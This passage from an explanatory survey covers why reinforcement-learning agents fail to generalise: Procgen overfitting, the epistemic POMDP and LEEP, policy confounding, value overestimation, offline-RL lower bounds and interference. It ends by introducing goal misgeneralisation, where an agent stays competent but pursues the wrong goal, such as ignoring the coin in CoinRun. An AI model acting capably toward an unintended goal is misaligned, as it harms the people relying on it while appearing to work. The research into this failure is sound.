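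An engineer who measures a low error on held-out demonstrations often can't tell which row applies. How well that error predicts reward can even depend on the loss function. Foster and colleagues trained imitation policies on Walker2d with 500-step episodes and, throughout training, compared the policies' validation loss with the reward they earned when run. The two tracked each other closely under log loss, but under squared error some policies with nearly the same validation loss earned quite different rewards.

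## Why do agents trained on many environments fail in new ones?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that RL agents trained in many computer-generated environments often fail in new ones, even when the same generator produces them. For example, an agent that learned to drive in a hundred generated towns might fail in another. These failures differ from those of a behaviour-cloned driver, which gets into trouble because it learned from states that someone else reached, whereas an RL agent learns from states it reaches itself.

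### Counting levels

Researchers already knew that agents could score well by memorizing actions when they were tested on their training games, as was then standard. An algorithm called Brute, which ignores the screen and searches for a good fixed sequence of actions, had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers usually guarded against this by adding randomness, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action ("sticky actions") or by varying the starting point.

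In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained and tested agents on separate sets of grid mazes. The agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and each random seed produced one maze layout, or "level". Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then played new ones. For each number of training levels, the best agents reached the highest possible reward in training, but their test rewards differed widely. Those trained on only 10 levels did badly on the test levels in every type of maze.

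Agents can memorise a small set of training levels, even though each level offers so many situations that 100 levels might have worked like a much larger dataset. To measure how much networks could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped good and bad objects in the training levels, keeping each level's swaps the same on every visit. When half the objects are swapped, no rule carries over to new levels, so a high training score can only come from memorising. Agents trained on few levels still scored close to the maximum. Sticky actions and random starts did not reliably prevent this.

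In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the effect in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs to the right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. The game later became known for agents that ignore the coin. They trained agents for 256 million steps with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one called IMPALA.

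| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, an agent trains for about 2.6 million steps on each one and still fails a third of new levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and new levels depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent sees only nearby cells and needs memory, IMPALA agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap disappeared only at around 128,000 training mazes.

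Procgen extended these measurements to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 levels. They also tried a setup similar to the usual one for Atari, in which the agent always plays the same levels in the same order. In most games the agent became competent at the first several levels, but when they shuffled the order at test time, they found it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

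In many Procgen games, training scores rose with the number of training levels once that number passed a threshold, whereas in supervised learning a bigger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to an implicit curriculum, since a varied set includes easy levels that teach skills useful on hard ones.

### What regularisation and augmentation recovered

Deep-RL researchers had seldom used supervised learning's standard remedies for overfitting, presumably because they tested agents on the training games, where overfitting doesn't show. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these remedies on 500 CoinRun levels: penalising large weights (L2 regularisation), switching off random units during training (dropout), batch normalisation, and data augmentation (painting randomly coloured rectangles over the image). All four helped, though dropout helped less than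 L2 regularisation. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of these. Replacing some of its actions with random ones helped about as much as rewarding it for keeping its choices spread out (an *entropy bonus*). This seems to contradict the maze experiments, but the ones with swapped objects were tests of whether randomness stops an agent from memorising, and an agent can memorise its training levels while also learning habits that work elsewhere.

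Later work made augmentation more effective. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes UCB-DrAC, which selects an image transformation for each game and regularises the policy and value function. Across the 16 Procgen games, it beat PPO and plain augmentation with the best transformation for each game. Combining it with a method that chooses which levels to replay raised the gain over PPO to 76%.

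This line of work hardly improved performance on two games, Maze and Heist. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) points out that augmentation and similar methods teach a policy to ignore irrelevant features, such as background colour. To solve a maze, however, the policy has to use the layout, which differs in every level.

### How a fully visible task becomes partly hidden

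In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that better image recognition could not fully solve the problem, because standard RL optimizes for the wrong kind of policy. They model a set of levels as a *contextual Markov decision process*, in which each state has two parts, s_t = (c, s′_t). The context c, such as the layout of a maze, stays fixed throughout an episode, while s′_t, such as the agent's position, changes. The agent trains on only a sample of the contexts.

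Their first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through windows would have been the better policy in new zoos, even though it was the worse one in every training zoo.

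The map hides nothing. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read it, and more training zoos would supply that. Ghosh and colleagues treat this lack (*epistemic uncertainty*) as if it were a hidden part of the state. After training on data D, many possible worlds M remain consistent with what the agent has seen. Imagine that each new episode draws one of these worlds according to its probability given D, and that nobody tells the agent which. The full state is then (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. They call this the *epistemic POMDP*, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. If the assumed prior over worlds is right, then

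$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right],$$

which means that the return to expect from policy π in new levels equals its return in the partially observed problem.

The equation follows almost directly from the definitions, but it lets us apply known results about POMDPs to generalisation. A fully observed problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. In a partially observed problem, the best policy generally uses memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to choose actions randomly.

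### The repeated guess

To isolate the effect, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly, and each wrong guess earns a reward of −1 and requires another guess about the same picture.

Suppose that on new pictures the agent's first guess is right 90% of the time. A deterministic policy without memory receives the same picture after a wrong guess and so gives the same answer. With a discount of 0.95, its expected cost is

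$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 2.0.$$

If a second, different guess would always be right, an agent that switches incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a twentieth of the penalty for repeating the first guess. Both agents score the same in training once they have learned the training pictures perfectly, because they never need a second guess.

An agent with no memory can still avoid the endless loop by guessing at random. Without discounting, its best policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the *square root* of the chance that the label is right. If two labels have chances of 90% and 10%, the agent guesses the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

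One-shot classification has no such gap. If the episode ends after the first guess, or equivalently if the discount is 0, the repeating agent and the switching agent both have an expected loss of 0.1. This loss is a weighted average, so putting all the probability on the most likely label minimises it. The 75/25 policy would have an expected loss of 0.3.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, on the game with 10,000 pictures and a limit of 20 guesses. They gave it every possible guess for every training picture in advance, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. DQN still learned to repeat its guesses. Two variants performed as well as DQN in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

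The agent that worked through the labels was an ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures, plus a rule against repeating a guess. Without that rule, it would have got stuck as DQN did. So in this game the loop causes the extra errors, and training on labels instead of reward would not have prevented them.

### Can an agent do worse than chance?

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), written for a wider audience, applies the same reasoning to mazes. An agent that wrongly walks into a wall is still in the same position with the same view, so it walks into the wall again. An agent that moved randomly would eventually move away.

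*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides evidence that this matters in practice. A policy network usually outputs a probability for each action, and a tester can sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, tested them both ways on new levels, and compared the results with random play.

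| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, where the agent digs for diamonds, the same trained network scored five times as much as random play when the tester sampled its actions from the policy, but only about half as much as random play when the tester chose them deterministically. Heist gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, so its average scores imply that random play completed about 32% of new levels, the sampled policy 29% and the deterministic policy 5%. The deterministic policy did better than the sampled one in FruitBot. That game scrolls steadily forward, so the agent cannot get stuck in one place, and a stray random action can make it collect something harmful.

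This pattern fits the repeated-mistake account, though Keshari calls that mechanism plausible and did not isolate it. The agents were also weak because they trained for only 8 million steps, and the benchmark recommends 25 million. In longer runs on three games, which also used many more parallel copies of each game, the Heist score rose to 6.94 on training levels but stayed at 3.00 on new levels, about the same as random play.

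These results also show that a worse policy can have a smaller generalisation gap. At 8 million steps on Heist, the gap was 1.54 when the agent sampled its actions and 0.71 when it took the likeliest action, which was the worse policy. Keshari checked the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the family that includes PPO), nine without explicitly choosing to at the point of evaluation. Their scores therefore already include whatever help randomness gives. Recent papers still use the standard 200 training levels, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for agents that learn from recorded play, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

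### LEEP, and learning when to hesitate

Some randomness helps, but an agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly. For example, an agent might descend a tree by making ten left-or-right choices, with the goal at either the far left or the far right, and return to the top after every failure. The best memoryless policy picks the first direction at random and then keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. A policy that also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later choice succeeds on only 19% of attempts, or 0.3% if there are fifty choices.

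Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), uses disagreement among several policies to detect uncertainty:

1. Draw four random, overlapping samples of the training levels and assign one policy to each.
2. Train each policy with PPO on its own sample.
3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from a combined policy.
4. In new levels, act according to the combined policy.

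The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If three policies choose left with 95% probability and the fourth chooses right with 95% probability, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. Averaging the four policies would instead choose left 72.5% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues used the maximum because an action may still be right even if most of the policies give it a low probability.

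The LEEP experiments used four games, Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, where earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance. Each game had 200 training levels and five runs. LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO's average with less variation between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

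LEEP follows its theory only loosely. The theorem behind it requires a penalty weight of at least √2·r_max/((1 − γ)²n), where r_max is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount and n is the number of policies. With rewards of up to 1, a discount of 0.99 and four policies, that is about 3,500. Ghosh and colleagues used a weight of 1, which they chose by trying several values on Maze. In Maze, four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so some of the gain comes from having several policies. But a multi-task method with a similar structure did not improve generalisation, which suggests that the way LEEP handles disagreement also matters.

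When LEEP's policies disagree, it can only act at random. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random actions with deliberate exploration. They trained a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible, and found that it generalised to new levels much better than a reward-seeking policy. With 200 training levels of Maze, its generalisation gap was 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for the reward-seeking policy. Their agent, ExpGen, follows a group of reward-seeking policies when they agree and explores when they do not. It solved 83% of new mazes, while the previous best method solved 66%. It also solved 74% of new Heist levels, so 200 levels are enough to learn something general about Heist, even though PPO often fails to.

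### How far the argument reaches

The argument explains why an error does so much more damage in a loop, but not why the agent makes the error. In the guessing game, the 10% error rate is an ordinary failure of supervised generalisation, and the loop multiplies its effect by twenty. A deeper network raised the CoinRun test score from 70.5% to 80.3% on the same number of levels, without giving the agent any new ability to recover from mistakes.

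The multiplier also requires an opportunity that the agent can miss, such as a second try or a chance to learn more before committing. There is less to gain when the first mistake ends the episode. BigFish fits this pattern, since larger fish eat the player and LEEP did not raise the average score. Dodgeball fits less well, because LEEP helped even though touching a wall ends the game.

Some of the formal results don't depend on a sequence of decisions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do worse on average than acting at random. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with 99% probability and −199 otherwise, and another always gives 0. Always taking the first action loses 1 per step on average, while choosing between the two at random loses 0.5. The comparison is the same with only one step, because it depends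 on the rare loss being much larger than the usual gain. A medical classifier that ignored the harm of a missed cancer would make the same mistake.

The theory is also about limited data, and it assumes that the prior over worlds is right. The uncertainty shrinks as the number of training levels grows, which agrees with the vanishing gaps in CoinRun. The theory offers no guarantee under a truly out-of-distribution change, such as ice after training on dry roads. An agent that notices its mistakes may still cope better on ice than one that repeats them, but the equation above does not show that it will.

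The best policy generally uses memory, but giving a network memory helps only if training makes the network use it to adapt. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes with the walls and goal hidden from view. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. They had predicted that such an agent would use its movements to work out which training maze it was in, and then follow the solution it remembered. Agents also needed memory in the CoinRun study's maze game, but those trained on 128,000 mazes solved 99% of new ones.

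## What does learning by trial and error add to the risk?

An RL agent trains in states that its own actions lead to, so it avoids the mismatch that a behaviour-cloned driver faces. But as it improves, it makes fewer mistakes and visits fewer kinds of state, so most of its later training data comes from its own successes. Many RL algorithms also train a network on targets that depend on the network's own predictions, so errors in those predictions get into the targets, which change as the network does. A classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs has none of these problems.

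### Habits that work only on the usual route

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) imagine an office robot that has learned by RL to fetch either coffee or copies from the printer. It takes the corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot heads for the coffee machine through the printer room, but it comes back with copies. In training, it was in the printer room only when someone had asked for copies, so it could do its job without remembering the order.

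In *policy confounding*, an agent's policy creates a correlation between its past and its present situation, and the agent comes to rely on it. For example, if an office robot goes to the printer room only when it has an order for copies, being in that room becomes a sign that it has such an order. The robot's own habits create this link, which becomes more reliable the more consistently the robot follows them. Classifiers also pick up accidental correlations, for example if most of the training photographs of left bends happen to show rain, but those correlations are in the data that people collected.

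The main experiment uses a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to enter the goal of the same colour at the far end. It receives a reward of +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent's input includes its past observations. A trained agent takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one, so it can choose the right goal from its location alone.

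If we find the trained agent on the upper path, the signal was certainly green, and going to the green goal earns +1. If we pick the agent up and put it on the upper path, the signal was green only half the time, and the same choice earns 0 on average. The formal definition rests on this difference. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

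$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent gets there by following its policy π. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) from outside, so that the agent could be in any state that looks the same under Φ.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in one where a patch of ice makes the agent slide from one path to the other. With PPO, which learns only from its current policy's episodes, the return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agent settled on its two routes. To check why, the researchers swapped the colour of the remembered signal and measured the change in the agent's action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the swap changed them a great deal near the goals. By 100,000 steps it made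 no difference there, so the network had learned to use the signal and then lost this ability through further successful practice.

Two other small grid worlds showed the same decline. In one, the agent always collected a key before walking to a door, and it failed when it started the test near the door without the key. In the other, the agent could see everything it needed, including which row it was in, but it never left the top row in training and did badly when a diversion forced it into the bottom one.

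DQN did well in both the training and the test versions of all three tasks. It learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, which in these runs still held data from earlier, worse policies. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer in the signal maze from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN's performance on ice also declined. Making 10% of its actions random fixed this. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the signal maze but not in the key task.

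Suau and colleagues designed these environments to produce the effect, and they leave open how common it is in realistic tasks. The effect also does not require a reward. A policy cloned from recordings of the finished agent would be trained on the same two routes and could just as easily learn to ignore the signal. Unlike the cloned policy, an RL agent starts with varied data, which narrows because the agent improves.

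### Taking over from a stranger

A person may hand control to a self-driving car in the middle of a manoeuvre, with the car at a speed and angle that its own policy would never have produced. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, built a test of this kind for simulated walking robots:

1. Train ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four robots, 160 agents in all.
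2. Let each agent run 200 episodes, and keep the 100 with the highest returns.
3. Pick five states from each of these episodes.
4. Start every other agent from those states and count how often the robot falls or otherwise fails.

The physics and the task stay the same, and each starting state is manageable, since another agent went on from it to a high return. The table shows the failure rate, in percent, when an agent took over from another trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed. The numbers in brackets are the rates when agents continued from their own states.

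| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.9) | 60.5 (0.6) | 81.6 (3.9) |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9 (0.8) | 36.9 (0.3) | 70.1 (0.0) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6 (0.4) | 19.8 (0.5) | 56.5 (0.9) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7 (0.6) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) |

SAC and TD3 both learn from replay buffers, and SAC also gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. They beat PPO on every robot except Ant, where PPO ranked between them. This fits the idea that broader training data helps, but a replay buffer alone doesn't prevent failure, since TD3 still failed more than half the time on the humanoid. Results also varied a lot between pairs of agents, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points around an average of 38% for SAC on the humanoid. Ant has four legs and is hard to tip over, so unfamiliar states did it little harm.

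Lan and colleagues found that each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a different posture. When they plotted the states that six agents visited, each agent's states hardly overlapped with the others'. An agent that took over from another had to move from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling, which it had rarely needed to practise.

Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. That may be right, but the relay test doesn't establish it. An agent could also fail because it has no experience of the stranger's postures, without having learned any misleading correlation.

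The SAC agents' value functions partly predicted failure. When these agents took over from other SAC agents on the humanoid, their average estimated value was 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. Lan and colleagues used this signal in a training method called Self-Trajectory Augmentation. It stores states from the agent's past episodes that once led to good rewards, and starts some new episodes from the stored states that now have the lowest estimated value. On the humanoid, SAC's failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38% to 6%, without reducing ordinary performance. Starting episodes from randomly chosen old states only reduced the failure rate to 20%.

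This method needs a simulator that can restart from any stored state, but it does not need data from other agents. The agent's own history contained enough variety to prevent most of the failures. Practising from the states of a single other agent raised the humanoid failure rate to 56%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent. With sixteen other agents, the rate was 13%.

### Values learned from the network's own predictions

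Many RL algorithms choose actions using an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In *Q-learning*, the method behind DQN, the training target after each step is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which adds the reward r to the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state s′. Researchers call this use of one prediction as a target for another *bootstrapping*. A label on a photograph can be wrong, but it does not get worse because the network is wrong. Here the network's errors enter its own targets, and taking the maximum favours errors that are too high.

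Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the largest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. If fresh errors of this size enter at every update and γ is 0.99, the bias b follows

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,(b_{\text{old}} + 1.54).$$

The estimated value is about 1.5 after one update, 3.0 after two and 97 after a hundred, and it tends towards about 150, while the true value is still 0. Real training averages over many updates, which makes the errors smaller, so the calculation shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

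Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if a state has m equally good actions, and their estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not independent. For ten actions and C = 1, the largest estimate is too high by at least a third.

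The bias does harm when it is larger in some places than in others, since adding 150 to every value would not change which action looks best. For example, a car might choose between a road it knows is worth exactly 1 and a junction with ten exits that are all worth 0, with estimation errors as above. At least one exit looks better than the road about 82% of the time, so the car usually makes the worse choice.

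Van Hasselt and colleagues also illustrated the problem by giving ten actions the same true value function and fitting a polynomial for each action to exact values at a few states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample exactly but had larger errors between the samples, so the overestimates grew. In ordinary regression, such errors at inputs the training data did not cover would go in both directions, but taking the maximum over actions turns them into a consistent upward bias.

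On Atari games, DQN's value estimates ended well above the returns that its policies actually earned. In the two games where the overestimation was most extreme, DQN's scores fell when the overestimation began. The agents played the games they had trained on, so these results are evidence about training, not about behaviour in new conditions.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy of the network to estimate its value. If the two had independent errors, the average in the ten-action example would be 0 instead of 1.54. But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial. The bias can also reverse. When actions differ in true value, the estimate used to choose an action sometimes selects an inferior one, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021)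 notes that the original double method can slightly underestimate the best value.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act has another protection against overestimation. If it overrates an action, it will probably try it, get a poor return and lower the estimate. In *offline RL*, also called batch RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates this way.

When a policy is trained on recorded data, the target for each step includes the value of the action that the new policy would take next. If the dataset contains nothing like that action, the network's estimate of its value is a guess, and training uses that guess as a target for earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting error *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

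Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on the one-legged Hopper robot. They trained an offline agent on three kinds of data:

- **Varied data:** a million steps that another DDPG agent had collected during training, with a lot of random noise in its actions.
- **Shared data:** the growing record of another DDPG agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same data at the same time.
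- **Expert data:** a million steps from a fully trained agent.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The shared-data case is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in which one chose the actions. The offline agent still did worse in every trial. With expert data, behaviour cloning would have trained the agent to copy the expert, but the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

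Extrapolation can make value estimates too high or too low. In the relay test, for example, the estimates were low in unfamiliar states. But a policy that maximises the estimates will choose actions whose values are overestimated.

The usual remedy is to make the policy cautious about actions that the data do not support. Fujimoto and colleagues propose Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ):

1. A generative model learns which actions the dataset contains in each kind of state, and proposes similar ones.
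2. A second network adjusts the proposals within a small range.
3. The agent takes the proposal with the highest estimated value.
4. During training, two value networks make separate estimates, and the target relies on the lower one, which penalises states where they disagree.

For finite, deterministic problems, they prove that a simple version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari data collected by a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and DQN with normal access to the game, while a version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than the existing algorithms. Other *pessimistic* methods let the agent choose any action but lower the estimated value of actions with little support in the data.

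Staying close to the recorded actions protects against unfamiliar actions in familiar states. If a car trained only on dry roads drives onto ice, the states are unfamiliar too, and the recorded actions may no longer be right.

### Good coverage is enough for regression, but not for offline RL

In ordinary regression, better data solves the problem under two conditions. The first is that the quantity to predict is a linear function of d known features of each input (the assumption of *realisability* again). The second is that the training data cover every direction in the space of features. The squared error in the estimated coefficients then shrinks in proportion to d/n with n examples, and the predictions are accurate even on a test distribution that differs from the training one.

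In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) make the same two assumptions about offline RL in a very favourable form. The value function of every policy is linear in the features, and the data cover all feature directions equally. The learner only has to estimate the return of one given policy, using separately recorded steps. They prove that the learner may still need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the horizon. When H is 1, the problem is ordinary regression and the difficulty disappears. With 20 features and a horizon of 10, the bound is about ten billion samples, for an environment with only 110 states and two actions.

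The example has ten levels, one for each decision. Each level has ten ordinary states, which the data cover, and one special state, which never appears in the data. The features of the special state are the sum of those of the ten ordinary states, divided by √10. Values are linear in the features, so if each ordinary state has value v, the special state has value 10v/√10, or about 3.2v. An action leads from every ordinary state to the special state on the next level, so this larger value carries back to the ordinary states one level earlier.

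An error in the estimated reward at the last level therefore grows by a factor of 3.2 at each level, and by a factor of 100,000 over ten levels. If the final reward averages 0.00001 instead of 0, the policy is worth 1 instead of 0. Each recorded final reward is either +1 or −1, so the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of about one in 100,000, which takes around ten billion flips. In regression, an error that grew by a factor of 3.2 once would be tolerable.

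Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions that remove the difficulty. The first is that the data have nearly the same distribution as the policy under evaluation would produce, so errors barely grow from step to step. The second is that bootstrapping from any linear value function gives another linear function, a much stronger assumption than realisability.

The example depends on special states that are missing from the data, which may seem unfair. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a stricter notion of coverage called *concentrability*, which limits how much more often any policy can visit a state and action than they appear in the data. Even with both concentrability and realisability, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with the number of states or exponentially in some other quantity. However, Tkachuk and Weisz (2024),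 in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, show that a manageable number suffices if the data have concentrability, every policy's value function is linear, and the recordings are complete trajectories instead of separate steps. Driving logs are usually complete trajectories, so the bounds for separate steps may be too pessimistic for them, provided the other two assumptions hold.

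*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that the number of queries (choices of which state and action to observe) a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the optimal value function is linear. The result is for problems with an infinite horizon and discount γ. Random noise plays no part in it, because the learner is told the exact reward and the exact probabilities of the next states for each state and action in the dataset. The dataset is also the best that someone who knows the whole class of possible problems could choose before seeing any results. With d = 21 in Zanette's formula and γ = 0.99, the learner needs more than ten trillion queries.

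In this construction, the agent can either accept a known return of 0.5 or choose from a continuous range of other actions. The other actions give no immediate reward, except possibly in one tiny region whose position differs from problem to problem. Transitions elsewhere reveal where the region is, but not whether it contains a reward. An online learner can find the region with 21 queries and check it for a reward with one more. An offline learner can also find the region, but a dataset of reasonable size is unlikely to include an action from inside it.

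These are worst cases, and real problems may be much easier. They also concern only policy-induced shift and do not show that learning from reward is fragile in general, because an online learner easily solves Zanette's problem.

### Moving targets

Even an online agent with plenty of data has to fit moving targets, which may affect how its network generalises. One way to study it is through *interference*, the effect that a training update on one input has on the network's output for another. To a first approximation, it is the inner product of the two gradients:

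$$\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_\theta f(u)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(v),$$

where f is the network's output, θ its weights, and u and v two inputs. If ρ is zero, learning about u changes nothing at v. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference between states cannot extrapolate at all, although high interference does not guarantee that it extrapolates correctly.

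*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared classifiers with agents that uncovered the same images one window at a time before guessing the label. (*Temporal-difference learning* is the general name for training values by bootstrapping.) Low interference went with a small generalisation gap in the classifiers, but with a large gap in the value-based agents that had enough training data, which suggests that these agents had memorised their training images. Agents trained by policy gradients, without a value function, mostly showed no strong correlation between interference and the gap.

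They then looked at how an update on one Atari frame affected the errors on frames up to 30 steps away. When the network learned to copy the fixed values of an already trained agent, an update usually reduced the errors on nearby frames as well. With Q-learning, the effect was less than a tenth as large. Relying less on bootstrapping made the gradients of neighbouring frames more alike, which suggests that bootstrapping is a cause. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly found that value-based agents update their networks almost like lookup tables, whereas a policy-gradient update in one state has a large effect on others.

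The contrast with supervised learning is less clear than this suggests. In the experiments by Bengio and colleagues, regression on labelled data behaved more like the value-based agents than like the classifiers, so part of the difference may come from predicting quantities instead of categories. The image tests also used new images from the same collection, which makes them out-of-sample tests, so it remains uncertain how interference affects behaviour when conditions really change. A network that treats each state separately will generalise poorly to new states, but it may be less likely to discard a detail such as the coloured signal. Suau and colleagues note that an agent with an actual lookup table avoids policy confounding, because each state keeps its own entry.

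Changing targets may also cause *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. This is primarily a training problem, because an agent that can no longer learn also stops improving in its original environment. It matters for new conditions mainly when the agent is meant to keep learning after deployment, such as a self-driving car adapting to its first winter.

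A related effect, *primacy bias*, occurs when an agent trains so heavily on its earliest and worst data that it cannot improve later. Suau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that policy confounding also contributes to this, because even a fixed random policy creates correlations, which may be hard to unlearn once a network relies on them.

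## Why do some agents stay competent but pursue the wrong goal?

Most of the failures described so far are easy to spot, such as a robot falling over or an agent repeatedly walking into the same wall. But an agent can also fail while acting competently. For example, a car could learn to find petrol stations in towns where the station is always at the northern edge. In a town with a central station, it might drive smoothly past the pumps and park at the northern edge.

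In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it acts capably but seems to maximise some other reward. In a *capability* failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents.

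"Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains an explicit plan. The failure also differs from exploiting a badly written reward, where the agent scores well on the reward it was given. The car that drives past the pumps scores badly on a reward that was correct all along.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of this failure. They modified games from Procgen, including CoinRun, which earlier researchers had used to measure overfitting. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps, on 100,000 levels unless they state otherwise, and then changed the conditions.

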